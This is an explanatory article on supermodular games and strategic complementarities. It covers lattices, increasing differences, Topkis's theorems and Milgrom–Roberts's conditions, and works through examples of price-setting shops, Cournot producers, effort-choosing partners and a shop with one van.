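# Supermodular games: when best responses rise together, and how a change of strategy coordinates can restore this

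## What does it mean for players' choices to reinforce one another?

Game theory studies decisions in which each player's gain depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Players' choices reinforce one another when a move to higher strategies by some players increases what the others gain from moving higher too. Games with this property are, roughly, the supermodular games. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) gives many economic examples, including bank runs, arms races, price competition and the spread of new technology. As more depositors withdraw from a bank, the rest have more reason to withdraw. Similarly, a newcomer gains more from joining a communication network when more people have already joined.

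Supermodular games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, even when payoffs are irregular or strategies are discrete, and among such equilibria there is always a largest and a smallest. Both properties depend on an order, meaning some way of ranking one strategy above another.

### Two shops setting prices

Two shops sell similar but not identical goods and have no costs. Each posts a price between 0 and 6. If shop 1 charges p₁ and shop 2 charges p₂, shop 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units and shop 2 sells 12 − 2p₂ + p₁. A shop therefore loses two sales for every unit it adds to its own price and picks up one for every unit its rival adds. (The ceiling of 6 keeps sales from going negative.)

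In the vocabulary of game theory the shops are the players, a price is a strategy, and a pair of prices, one for each shop, is a strategy profile. A player's payoff is what it gets out of a profile, here its profit:

p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂) for shop 1, and p₂(12 − 2p₂ + p₁) for shop 2.

With p₂ fixed, shop 1's profit changes at the rate 12 − 4p₁ + p₂ as it raises its price. The rate is positive at low prices and negative at high ones, so profit peaks where the rate is zero, at p₁ = 3 + p₂/4. This price is shop 1's best response to p₂, the strategy that gives it the highest payoff against the other player's strategy. By the same calculation, shop 2's best response to p₁ is 3 + p₁/4.

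A pure equilibrium, usually called a pure Nash equilibrium, is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. "Pure" means that nobody randomises. For the shops, both equations must hold at once. Substituting the second into the first gives p₁ = 3 + 3/4 + p₁/16, so p₁ = 4 and p₂ = 4. Each shop sells 8 units and earns 32. Neither can earn more by changing its price alone, although both would earn 36 if they could commit to charging 6.

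The best response 3 + p₂/4 rises with the rival's price p₂, from 3 when p₂ = 0 to 4.5 when p₂ = 6. Profits at a few whole-number prices show why.

| Shop 1's price | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Raising its price from 3 to 4 brings shop 1 no gain when the rival charges 2, a gain of 2 when the rival charges 4, and a gain of 4 when the rival charges 6. Raising it from 4 to 5 brings a loss of 4, a loss of 2, and no change in the same three cases. Every price increase is better for shop 1 when the rival charges more, because more customers then pay shop 1's higher price.

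The table also contains two ties. If shop 1 could charge only 3, 4 or 5, then 3 and 4 would both be best responses to a rival at 2, and 4 and 5 would both be best responses to a rival at 6. Because a player can have several best responses, the phrase "the best response rises" is ambiguous. As the rival moves from 2 to 4 to 6, the smallest best response goes 3, 4, 4 and the largest goes 4, 4, 5, so neither falls.

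### Strategic complements and substitutes

Strategies are strategic complements if a rise in one player's strategy makes the others want to raise theirs, and strategic substitutes if it makes them want to lower theirs. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper usually cited by its 1985 journal date. Their test uses marginal profit, the extra profit a firm gets from playing slightly more aggressively. Strategies are complements when more aggressive play by one firm (a lower price or a higher quantity) raises its competitors' marginal profit, and substitutes when such play lowers it.

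The standard example of substitutes is Cournot competition, in which producers choose quantities. Suppose two producers sell quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same good at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂, again with no costs. Producer 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so its best response is 6 − q₂/2. When producer 2 sells more, the price falls, so an additional unit earns producer 1 less and it cuts back. The equilibrium is again 4 and 4, but each producer now responds to an increase in the other's quantity by reducing its own.

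Bulow and his co-authors found that prices and quantities can each be either complements or substitutes. Quantities can be complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage. For example, if buyers spend 12 in total whatever the price, producer 1's revenue is 12q₁/(q₁ + q₂), and one more unit adds about 12q₂/(q₁ + q₂)². That amount grows with q₂ when producer 1 is the larger seller and shrinks when it is the smaller. So at the same pair of quantities, the larger firm wants to produce more when its rival does, while the smaller firm wants to produce less.

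*Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) distinguishes strategic complementarities from spillovers. A spillover exists when a rise in one player's strategy changes another's payoff, and a strategic complementarity exists when it raises the other's best strategy. The shops have both. But if a rise in shop 2's price added the same amount to shop 1's profit whatever shop 1 charged, there would be a spillover and no complementarity, since shop 1 would have no reason to change its own price.

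Cooper and John wanted to explain how an economy can get stuck at low activity when a better equilibrium is available. Two business partners can get stuck in the same way. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1. A partner who puts in x while the other puts in y receives 2xy − x²/2, so the best response to y is 2y, capped at 1. Neither gains by working alone, so zero effort from both is an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 each. Full effort from both is another, with a payoff of 1.5 each.

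The shops have no such second equilibrium, though their strategies are also complements. Cooper and John showed that when players are in identical positions, complementarity is necessary but not sufficient for more than one symmetric equilibrium. A player's best response must also rise at least one for one with the others' strategy somewhere, because between two equilibria it has to rise by as much as their strategy does. The partners' best response rises by two units for each unit increase in the other's strategy over part of its range, while the shops' rises by only a quarter of a unit.

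### Orders, joins and meets

Any two different prices can be ranked, because one is always higher. Strategies are often more complicated than a single number. A shop may choose a price and an advertising budget together, so its strategy is a pair of numbers. We usually compare pairs component by component, so one pair is higher than another if it is at least as high in both components and strictly higher in at least one. For example, (3, 5) is higher than (2, 4), but (2, 5) and (3, 4) cannot be compared because each is higher in one component. An order that may leave two strategies unranked is called a partial order.

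Incomparable elements can still have common bounds. The join of two elements is the lowest element that is at least as high as both, and the meet is the highest element that is at most as high as both. For pairs of numbers, the join takes the larger entry in each place and the meet takes the smaller, so the join of (2, 5) and (3, 4) is (3, 5) and their meet is (2, 4). Plotted on a graph, the four points are the corners of a rectangle, with the join at the top right and the meet at the bottom left.

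A lattice is an ordered set in which every two elements have a join and a meet. The plane is a lattice. The lecture slides *Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2024) give another example, the collection of all subsets of a set, where one subset is higher than another if it contains it, the join is the union and the meet is the intersection. A shop deciding which product lines to stock chooses from a lattice of this kind, so strategies need not be numbers. The pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1 do not form a lattice. A shopkeeper with one hour to divide between the till and the shelves can choose (1, 0) or (0, 1), but no feasible choice is at least as high as both.

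In a complete lattice, every nonempty subset, however large, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The numbers from 0 to 6, including both endpoints, form a complete lattice. Without the endpoints, every two numbers still have a join and a meet, but the set as a whole has no upper bound inside itself. This matters because the theory often uses sequences of ever higher strategies, which need a limit within the strategy set.

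Finally, a sublattice is a subset of a lattice that contains the join and meet of any two of its elements, computed in the larger lattice. A subset can be a lattice without being a sublattice, as Milgrom and Roberts illustrate with the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Considered alone, these points form a lattice in which the join of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, 2), the only one of the four at least as high as both. In the plane, however, the join of those two points is (1, 1), which is not in the set. A player whose options are these four points can go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) or to (0, 1) but not to (1, 1), so an argument that combines two good strategies into a third may produce one that the player cannot use.

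Strategy profiles can also be ranked: one profile is at least as high as another when every player's strategy is at least as high. In the partnership, the two equilibria are the smallest and largest profiles, because every other profile lies between zero effort from both players and full effort from both.

### From Topkis to Milgrom and Roberts

The idea that one activity can raise the marginal value of another goes back to Edgeworth in 1881, according to Vives (2007), *Games of Strategic Complementarities*. The mathematics of supermodular games came from operations research. Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, gave general conditions under which the solutions of an optimisation problem rise with a parameter. (A submodular function is a supermodular one with its sign reversed, so minimising one amounts to maximising the other.) In 1979 Topkis applied this to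 games, where the parameter facing each player is what the others do, and proved that equilibria exist, including a largest and a smallest. Economists made little use of the method until Vives applied it to oligopoly in a 1985 working paper. The published version, Vives (1990), analyses the existence and ordering of equilibria without assuming, as older existence proofs had, that payoffs are quasiconcave, which for a single price means having no more than one peak. Milgrom and Roberts came to the subject from studying modern manufacturing, in which a firm's decisions on technology, product design and pricing support one another. Their 1990 paper slightly weakened the definition of a supermodular game, added many examples, and extended the results from equilibrium play to several other accounts of how players might behave.

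In optimisation, the similar-sounding term "monotone game" refers to a condition akin to concavity, not to rising best responses. Let g(x) be the list of rates at which each player's payoff changes with its own strategy at the profile x. The game is monotone in this sense if (g(x) − g(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0 for all profiles x and y. The Cournot game above satisfies this condition, although its best responses fall. The partnership has rising best responses but violates the condition, since the product is +2 when x is full effort from both partners and y is zero effort from both.

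### An order that the analyst supplies

In the two-shop game, a high price need not count as a high strategy. Suppose we instead measure shop 2's strategy by its discount from the ceiling price, d₂ = 6 − p₂, so that a bigger discount is a higher strategy. Shop 1's best response is then 4.5 − d₂/4 and shop 2's is 3 − p₁/4. Each shop's best response now falls as the other's strategy rises, so the strategies have become substitutes, even though the shops, their options and their profits have not changed.

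The same device can also turn substitutes into complements. In the Cournot game, a textbook case of substitutes, we can describe producer 2 by the output it holds back, h₂ = 12 − q₂. Producer 1's best response is then h₂/2 and producer 2's is 6 + q₁/2, so each rises with the other's choice. Changes other than reversal can matter too. Milgrom and Roberts describe an arms race over many periods that is supermodular if we compare strategies by the stock of weapons in each period, but not if we compare them by the amount invested in each period.

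How many games the theory covers depends on whether the order on strategies is part of the game or chosen by the modeller, as Vives and Vravosinos (2024) point out in *Strategic complementarity in games*. When best responses are decreasing in the coordinates first used to describe a game, the obstacle to applying the theory may be the game itself or only that choice of coordinates. We cannot tell which from the original formulas alone.

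## What do increasing differences and supermodularity require of a payoff?

In a supermodular game, each player's strategies are ordered and payoffs satisfy two inequalities. Increasing differences relates a player's own strategy to the other players' strategies. Supermodularity relates the components of a single strategy, such as a shop's price and its advertising budget. In a table with two rows and two columns, both require the payoff gain from moving to the higher row to be at least as large in the higher column as in the lower one.

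### Four payoffs

Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, uses the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 3, which fit a small story. Two people each decide whether to join a messaging network. Joining counts as 1 and staying out as 0. Player 1 receives:

| Player 1 | Player 2 stays out (0) | Player 2 joins (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out (0) | 0 | 1 |
| Joins (1) | 1 | 3 |

Joining brings player 1 a gain of 1 if player 2 stays out and a gain of 2 if player 2 joins. The gain from the higher strategy does not fall when the other player moves up, so this payoff has increasing differences. With player 1's strategy written first, the condition is

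f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0).

Moving terms across gives f(1,1) + f(0,0) ≥ f(1,0) + f(0,1), or 3 + 0 ≥ 1 + 1. Rearranging again gives f(1,1) − f(1,0) ≥ f(0,1) − f(0,0), so player 1 benefits more from player 2 joining when player 1 has also joined. Increasing differences are therefore symmetric in the two arguments. If increasing the first raises the return to increasing the second, the reverse is also true.

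This symmetry holds within one player's payoff and implies nothing about the other player's. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Heads counts as the higher strategy. Player 1's gain from switching from tails to heads is −2 when player 2 shows tails and +2 when player 2 shows heads. Player 2's gain from the same switch is +2 when player 1 shows tails and −2 when player 1 shows heads. Player 1's payoff has increasing differences, player 2's does not, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

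For larger strategy sets, let x and x′ be two strategies of one player with x higher, and let y and y′ be two profiles of the others' strategies with y higher. Increasing differences require

f(x, y) − f(x′, y) ≥ f(x, y′) − f(x′, y′)

for every such choice. This definition uses only the two orders. Supermodularity also needs joins and meets. Write a ∨ b for the join of a and b, and a ∧ b for their meet. A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for all a and b,

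f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a ∨ b) + f(a ∧ b).

The table defines a function on four points of the plane, and the order ranks every pair of these points except (1,0) and (0,1). Their join is (1,1) and their meet is (0,0), so the supermodular inequality is the one the table already satisfied.

### When a strategy has several components

If a is at most b, their join is b and their meet is a, so both sides of the supermodular inequality equal f(a) + f(b). Every function on a totally ordered set, where any two elements can be ranked, is therefore supermodular. For example, if a shop chooses only a price, its profit is supermodular in that price whatever the shape of its profit curve.

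The condition has force when a strategy has several components. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, gives a case in which increasing differences hold and one component still moves the wrong way. A player chooses two numbers x and y and receives

3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y²,

where t is outside the player's control and can stand for a rival's strategy. One more unit of t adds 3 to the marginal gain from x and 1 to the marginal gain from y, so the payoff has increasing differences. But the two activities share the cost (x + y)², and each unit of one lowers the marginal gain from the other by 2. For t between 2/5 and 4, the best choice is x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6. When t rises from 1 to 2, x goes from 0.5 to 1.33 and y drops from 0.5 to 0.33.

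Sarver explains the drop with two managers, one in charge of x and one in charge of y, who both want the highest total and respond to each other's previous choice. After t rises to 2, they first increase their activities to 1.25 and 0.75. Each then responds to the other's increase by cutting back, to 1.125 and 0.375. They continue to alternate between increases and cuts until they settle at 1.33 and 0.33. Because the adjustments go in both directions, the effect of t on each activity separately does not determine where y ends up. If the shared cost were √(x + y), more of one activity would lower the marginal cost of the other, the payoff would be supermodular in x and y together, and both choices would rise with t.

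A player's payoff need not have increasing differences in the strategies of two other players. Suppose player 1 receives s₁(s₂ + s₃) − s₂s₃, where sᵢ is player i's strategy. The last term gives this payoff decreasing differences in s₂ and s₃, so it is not supermodular in all three strategies at once. But the last term does not depend on s₁, so it has no effect on which s₁ is best.

### Checking two components at a time

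A function of n numbers is supermodular if and only if it has increasing differences in every pair of its components, with the rest held fixed. Yildiz, in *Supermodularity*, credits this theorem to Topkis. It lets us check supermodularity two components at a time instead of comparing every pair of points.

Supermodularity implies increasing differences. If x > x′ are values of one component and y > y′ are values of another, the points (x, y′) and (x′, y) have join (x, y) and meet (x′, y′). The supermodular inequality for these two points is the inequality for increasing differences.

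The converse takes two steps. First, increasing differences in each pair of components imply that the gain from raising one component does not fall when all the others rise together, because we can raise the others one at a time and the gain does not fall at any stage.

Second, take any points a and b, and compare the upper walk from b up to a ∨ b with the lower walk from a ∧ b up to a. Both raise one component at a time, in the same order. For a = (3, 1, 2) and b = (1, 2, 1), the walks are as follows.

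| Step | Upper walk | Lower walk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| First component from 1 to 3 | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Third component from 1 to 2 | (3, 2, 2) | (3, 1, 2) |

Both walks change only the components where a has the larger entry, raising each from b's entry to a's. At each step, the other components are at least as high on the upper walk as on the lower, so by the first part of the argument f gains at least as much on the upper walk. Summing these gains over the steps gives f(a ∨ b) − f(b) ≥ f(a) − f(a ∧ b), which is the supermodular inequality.

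Yildiz proves a more general version in the lecture notes that covers products of any lattices, for example when each player's strategy is a pair of numbers. In that version, f must also be supermodular within each component.

### Topkis's test

For smooth functions we can replace the pairwise comparison with a derivative. Suppose f has continuous second derivatives on a box, meaning that each component ranges over an interval. Topkis's characterisation theorem, as Milgrom and Roberts state it, is that f is supermodular on the box if and only if

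∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for all i ≠ j, at every point of the box.

The pure second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ² can have any sign.

A payoff f has increasing differences if f(x, y) − f(x′, y) − f(x, y′) + f(x′, y′) ≥ 0 whenever x > x′ and y > y′. The left side equals the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle with those four corners, so the inequality holds if the mixed derivative is never negative. If the mixed derivative is negative at some point, it is negative on a small rectangle around that point, and the inequality fails there. The pure derivatives do not matter because a term that depends on one component alone cancels out of the left side.

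In the two-shop game, shop 1 earns p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂). The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere for both shops, so the integral equals the area of the rectangle. When shop 1 raises its price from 3 to 4, it gains 0 if the rival charges 2 and 2 if the rival charges 4. The gain grows by 2, which is the area of a rectangle with sides 1 and 2. The pure second derivative, −4, gives each profit curve a single peak but is not needed for the test.

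Yildiz treats the general linear case, with any number of firms and different unit costs. The mixed derivative of firm i's profit is then the number of sales it gains when firm j raises its price by one unit. The game is supermodular whenever none of these derivatives is negative. They would be negative if people used the firms' goods together, as with printers and ink. In the Cournot game, where producer 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), the mixed derivative is −1, so the game fails this test.

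A strategy with several components requires more checks. Suppose shop 1 also chooses a number a of leaflets, which bring in a(6 − p₁) extra sales because the people who read them are bargain hunters. This adds ap₁(6 − p₁) to revenue. The mixed derivative in p₁ and a is 6 − 2p₁, which is positive for prices below 3 and negative above. Profit is therefore not supermodular in the shop's own strategy over the full range of prices from 0 to 6, but it would be if the shop could never charge more than 3.

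Sarver gives a version of the test that requires the payoff to be differentiable only in the player's own strategy, which must range over an interval. Increasing differences then hold exactly when the player's marginal payoff does not fall as the rival's strategy rises. The test therefore applies even when the rival has only two or three options.

### The four conditions on a game

Milgrom and Roberts allow finitely or infinitely many players. In their 1990 definition, a game with an order on each player's strategies is supermodular if the following conditions hold for every player:

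1. The player's strategy set is a complete lattice.
2. The payoff has a finite upper bound, is order upper semi-continuous in the player's own strategy, and is order continuous in the others' strategies.
3. The payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy, for any given strategies of the others.
4. The payoff has increasing differences in the player's own strategy and the others' strategies.

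The first condition gives each player a highest and a lowest strategy, and ensures that every rising or falling sequence of strategies has a limit in the strategy set. It also excludes some ordinary constraints, such as the shopkeeper having a single hour to divide between the till and the shelves. Yildiz's notes explain that every sublattice of n-dimensional space is a combination of constraints on two components at a time, so a cap on the sum of three or more activities cannot define a sublattice.

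The second condition concerns chains, which are sets of strategies in which any two can be ranked. A payoff is order continuous if it tends to its value at the chain's least upper bound as strategies climb the chain, and to its value at the greatest lower bound as they descend. Order upper semi-continuity is weaker because it allows the payoff to jump up at the limit, but not down.

A price war between shops with identical goods violates the weaker requirement. Suppose customers buy 12 − p units in total at the lower price p, and split evenly if the prices are equal. If the rival charges 4, a shop earns almost 32 by charging slightly less, but only 16 by matching the price. The shop can improve on any price below 4 by moving closer to 4, so it has no best response. The requirement does allow the jump caused by a fixed cost that a producer pays only if it produces something. Profit approaches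 a loss as output shrinks towards zero, then jumps up to zero when output stops.

On some lattices, however, order continuity places no restriction on a payoff. Milgrom and Roberts give an example that they credit to Michihiro Kandori. The set consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) together with all pairs of positive numbers that add up to 1. Two different pairs of this kind cannot be ranked. Their join is (1, 1) and their meet is (0, 0), so the set is a complete lattice. No chain has more than three elements, so every function on the set is order continuous. But the function x₁ − x₂ has no maximum, because it approaches 1 as x₁ approaches 1 but never reaches it, and it equals 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

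This function is not supermodular. Its values at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) add up to 1.4, while its values at their join and meet add up to 0. A bounded supermodular function on the same set must have a maximum. If it had none, there would be two different diagonal points with values as close as we like to the least upper bound M. The values at the two corners, which are the join and meet of those points, would then add up to at least 2M, so one corner would reach M and be a maximum after all.

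A more general form of this argument proves that the conditions on a player's own strategy guarantee a best response. Let M be the least upper bound of the player's payoffs against given strategies of the others. A strategy's shortfall is M minus its payoff. Since no payoff exceeds M, supermodularity implies that the shortfall of a meet is at most the sum of the two shortfalls. Choose strategies with shortfalls of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each n, take the meet of all of them from the nth onwards. By upper semi-continuity, this infinite meet has a shortfall of at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, the sum of the bounds from the nth onwards. These meets rise with n, because each one leaves out a strategy that the previous one included. By upper semi-continuity again, their limit has a shortfall of zero, so it is a best response.

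Full order continuity in the others' strategies has a different use. When all players adjust upwards round after round, it ensures that payoff comparisons along the way still hold in the limit. The third condition also allows us to combine several best responses into a largest and a smallest one, and the fourth keeps both from falling when the others move up. Yildiz's slides fold these last two conditions into one inequality. For own strategies x and x′, and for profiles y and y′ of the others with y at least as high as y′,

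f(x ∨ x′, y) + f(x ∧ x′, y′) ≥ f(x, y) + f(x′, y′).

Setting y = y′ gives supermodularity in the player's own strategy. Taking x′ to be higher than x gives increasing differences.

The four conditions do not require a payoff to be concave or differentiable. If shop 1 had to pay a fee that went up and down several times as its price rose, its profit could have many peaks, but increasing differences would still hold because the fee depends only on shop 1's own price. If a team's output is the effort of its least active member, min(x, y), the output has a kink wherever x = y, but raising x never adds less when y is higher.

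The definition also does not require strategy sets to be convex or connected. A shop may choose among the prices 3, 4 and 5, or it may either give its goods away or charge any price from 3 to 6. A strategy can also be a whole function, such as a price for every moment of the day. Milgrom and Roberts note that in the standard function spaces called Lₚ, the functions between a given lower and upper function form a complete lattice.

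### Sums, limits and rescaled payoffs

Both inequalities compare sums of payoff values, so if two functions satisfy the same inequality, their sum does too, as does either function multiplied by a positive number. Any average of the functions with positive weights therefore satisfies it as well. So if a player is unsure which of several supermodular payoffs applies, and assigns them probabilities that do not depend on anyone's strategy, the player's expected payoff is also supermodular.

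Pointwise limits also preserve both properties, because a "greater than or equal" inequality still holds in the limit. A strict inequality may become an equality. For example, the gain from raising x in the function xy/n grows strictly with y for every n, but as n increases the functions tend to zero, where the gain is zero for every y.

Vives and Vravosinos point out that partial maximisation also preserves supermodularity. Suppose f is supermodular in x and z together, where z comes from a lattice, and let F(x) be the highest value of f over all z. If u is the best z at the point a, and v is the best z at the point b, then

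F(a) + F(b) = f(a, u) + f(b, v) ≤ f(a ∨ b, u ∨ v) + f(a ∧ b, u ∧ v) ≤ F(a ∨ b) + F(a ∧ b).

So if a firm always sets its staffing optimally for its price and advertising budget, we can leave staffing out of the model and the payoff will still be supermodular in price and advertising.

The product of two supermodular functions need not be supermodular. The functions x and −y are both supermodular, since each depends on only one component, but their product −xy is not.

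An increasing transformation of payoffs can also destroy increasing differences. Yildiz takes the square root of each payoff in the network table, which turns 0, 1, 1 and 3 into 0, 1, 1 and about 1.73. Player 1 now gains 1 from joining when player 2 stays out but only 0.73 when player 2 joins, so increasing differences fail. Player 1 still prefers to join in both cases, because best responses to given opponents' strategies depend only on which payoff is larger, and an increasing transformation never changes that. Supermodularity also depends on the size of payoff differences, so a transformation such as the logarithm can sometimes create increasing differences where the original payoffs lacked them.

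## Why do increasing differences make best responses rise?

If shop 1 can charge only 3, 4 or 5, its best response to a rival charging 4 is a price of 4, which earns 2 more than a price of 3. If the rival raises its price to 6, increasing differences imply that shop 1 still earns at least 2 more at 4 than at 3, so 3 cannot be its new best response. If the shop could charge any price from 0 to 6, the same argument would rule out every price below 4.

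Topkis's monotonicity theorem extends this argument to players with several best responses and to strategies with several components, where sometimes neither of two strategies is higher than the other.

### Ranking sets of best responses

When a player has several best responses, "best responses rise" means that the set of best responses rises in the strong set order. Set A lies below set B in this order if, for every a in A and every b in B, the meet of a and b is in A and their join is in B. For sets of numbers, this means that whenever some a in A is larger than some b in B, both numbers belong to both sets.

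In Yildiz's example, {0, 1, 2, 3} lies below {1, 2, 3, 4} in the strong set order, but {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5} does not, because 2.5 is larger than 1 and so would have to belong to {1, 2, 3, 4}. One closed interval lies below another exactly when each of its endpoints is at most the corresponding endpoint of the other. For two single strategies, the strong set order is the ordinary order.

A set can fail to rise in the strong set order even if neither its smallest nor its largest element falls. Suppose a shop's best prices are 3, 4 and 5 when its rival's price is low, but only 3 and 5 when the rival's price is high. The strong set order fails because 4 is in the first set and is larger than 3, which is in the second set, but 4 is missing from the second set. Increasing differences rule this out. If 4 earns as much as 3 when the rival's price is low, it earns at least as much as 3 when the rival's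 price is high. Since 3 is a best price in that case, 4 must be one too.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a player's payoff f is supermodular in the player's own strategy and has increasing differences in that strategy and the others' strategies. Topkis's theorem is that if y and y′ are profiles of the others' strategies, with y at least as high as y′, then the set of best responses to y′ lies below the set of best responses to y in the strong set order.

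To prove it, let x be any best response to y and x′ any best response to y′. We need to show that x ∧ x′ is a best response to y′ and x ∨ x′ is a best response to y, which we can do with four inequalities.

| Inequality | Reason |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ f(x′, y′) − f(x ∧ x′, y′) | x′ is a best response to y′ |
| f(x′, y′) − f(x ∧ x′, y′) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, y′) − f(x, y′) | f is supermodular in the player's own strategy |
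| f(x ∨ x′, y′) − f(x, y′) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, y) − f(x, y) | f has increasing differences, and x ∨ x′ is at least as high as x |
| f(x ∨ x′, y) − f(x, y) ≤ 0 | x is a best response to y |

The right-hand side of each inequality is the left-hand side of the next, so the inequalities form a chain that starts and ends at 0, and every difference in it equals 0. The meet x ∧ x′ gives the same payoff as x′ against y′, so it is also a best response to y′. The join x ∨ x′ gives the same payoff as x against y, so it is also a best response to y.

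If strategies are single numbers and x′ is larger than x, then x ∧ x′ is x and x ∨ x′ is x′. The supermodularity step is then an equality, so only the argument about the shop is needed. Moving up from x to x′ does not lower the player's payoff against y′, so it does not lower it against y either.

The proof involves no limits or derivatives. The only fact it uses about the others' two profiles is that one is at least as high as the other, so the set of such profiles need not be a lattice. The theorem does not guarantee that a best response exists, so Sarver adopts the convention that the empty set lies both below and above every other set. The continuity conditions in the definition of a supermodular game ensure existence.

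### Why the largest and smallest best responses rise

When y = y′, the theorem implies that if x and x′ are both best responses to the profile y, then so are x ∧ x′ and x ∨ x′. The set of best responses to y is therefore a sublattice of the player's strategies.

This is why a largest best response exists even when strategies have several components. Suppose a strategy is a list of n numbers, the strategy set is closed and bounded, and the payoff is continuous. For each component, Sarver picks a best response with the highest value of that component. Joining these n best responses one after another gives a best response that no other best response exceeds in any component. The smallest best response is found the same way, using the lowest values and meets.

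A strategy that is a whole function has infinitely many components, so a finite number of joins may not reach the largest best response. Milgrom and Roberts instead use chains of best responses. The least upper bound of any such chain is also a best response, because payoffs cannot jump down at the limit. Zorn's lemma, a standard result of set theory, then gives a best response with no other best response above it. This one is the largest, because if some best response were not below it, the join of the two would be a higher best response.

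Let h′ and h be the largest best responses to y′ and y. By the theorem, h ∨ h′ is a best response to y, so it is at most h. It is also at least h′, so h′ is at most h. Let l′ and l be the smallest best responses to y′ and y. By the theorem, l ∧ l′ is a best response to y′, so it is at least l′. It is also at most l, so l′ is at most l. The fixed-point arguments for equilibrium start from these two rising functions.

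### When every best response rises

The theorem does not guarantee that a player's chosen strategy rises when the player has several best responses. Suppose a player's payoff does not depend on its own strategy. Increasing differences hold, because the gain from moving up is always 0, and every strategy is always a best response. The player could then join a network exactly when the other person stays out, so its chosen best response would fall as the other's strategy rises.

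Strict increasing differences exclude this. They require that for x higher than x′ and y higher than y′,

f(x, y) − f(x′, y) > f(x, y′) − f(x′, y′).

Every best response to y is then at least as high as every best response to y′. Suppose instead that x is a best response to y, x′ is a best response to y′, and x is not at least as high as x′. Then x ∨ x′ is strictly higher than x, so the increasing-differences step in the chain is strict, and the chain gives 0 < 0, a contradiction.

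Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, call one set "completely lower" than another when each of its elements is at or below every element of the other. Two such sets can share at most one strategy. When the shop can only charge 3, 4 or 5, its sets of best responses are ordered this way as its rival's price goes from 2 to 4 to 6, so its price never falls, whichever best response it picks in each case. For smooth games, Vives and Vravosinos show that the same holds when the mixed derivatives between a player's own components and the others' components are all strictly positive.

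Strictly increasing differences do not make the best response strictly increasing. The shop can charge 4 in all three cases. Similarly, each partner in the effort game has strictly increasing differences, but once the other's effort reaches one half, the best response stays at the maximum of 1.

### The route through calculus

Calculus also gives the direction in which a best response moves, and it gives the speed as well. Suppose a player chooses a number x, the other player chooses a number y, and the best response x*(y) lies strictly inside the player's range. The marginal payoff is then zero at the best response:

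∂f/∂x (x*(y), y) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to y and rearranging gives

slope of x*(y) = (∂²f/∂x∂y) / (−∂²f/∂x²).

At a peak where the payoff curves downwards, the denominator is positive, so the slope has the same sign as the mixed derivative. For shop 1, the mixed derivative is 1 and the own second derivative is −4, so the slope is 1/4, which matches the best response 3 + p₂/4.

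In Sarver's account, this method uses the implicit function theorem and requires a best response for every y, a payoff with continuous second derivatives, strict concavity in the player's own strategy, and a best response away from the ends of the range. Topkis's theorem doesn't require the last three, and it allows the range to be a few separate points.

The difference matters in ordinary problems. A monopolist sells q units at a price of 12 − q, pays c for each unit, and pays a further 16 if it produces anything. When c = 5, the best positive output is 3.5, which loses 3.75, so the monopolist produces nothing. When c = 3, an output of 4.5 earns a profit of 4.25. The formula gives a rise from 3.5 to 4.5, half a unit for each unit that c falls, because it follows the best positive output, even though producing nothing is better when c = 5. The optimal output actually jumps from 0 to 4.5.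 Topkis's theorem covers this jump because a fall in c increases the gain from moving to any higher output.

The calculus route can also impose conditions that don't affect the answer. In Sarver's general monopoly problem, the mixed derivative depends only on how marginal cost changes, but concavity of profit usually requires assumptions about demand, for instance that the price falls faster and faster as output grows. The order argument doesn't require any assumptions about the shape of demand.

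Without concavity, the formula can give a slope with the wrong sign. Suppose profit has two peaks with a valley between them. The marginal payoff is also zero at the bottom of the valley, but the own second derivative is positive there, so a positive mixed derivative makes the formula's slope negative. The bottom of the valley does move left as y rises, but the player never chooses that point.

Calculus also gives the size of the response, which Topkis's theorem does not. The size can matter because the number of symmetric equilibria depends on whether a best response somewhere rises at least one for one.

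### Why the player's own strategy needs a condition

Increasing differences alone are enough when a strategy is a single number. With two or more components they are not, as Sarver's two managers showed, and the failure can happen even when each component is a yes-or-no choice. A shop has one van. It can offer home delivery (a = 1) or not (a = 0), and it can run a market stall (b = 1) or not (b = 0). A rival's price, on a scale from 0 to 1, is t. The shop receives

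2ta + (1 + 0.5t)b − 10ab,

where the last term is the cost of doing both with one van.

| Shop's choice | t = 0 | t = 2/3 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery only | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Stall only | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Both | −9 | −7.33 | −6.5 |

Raising t from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the gain from delivery and 0.5 to the gain from the stall, whatever the shop does with the other activity, so increasing differences hold throughout. Yet the best choice switches from the stall alone to delivery alone, so b falls from 1 to 0.

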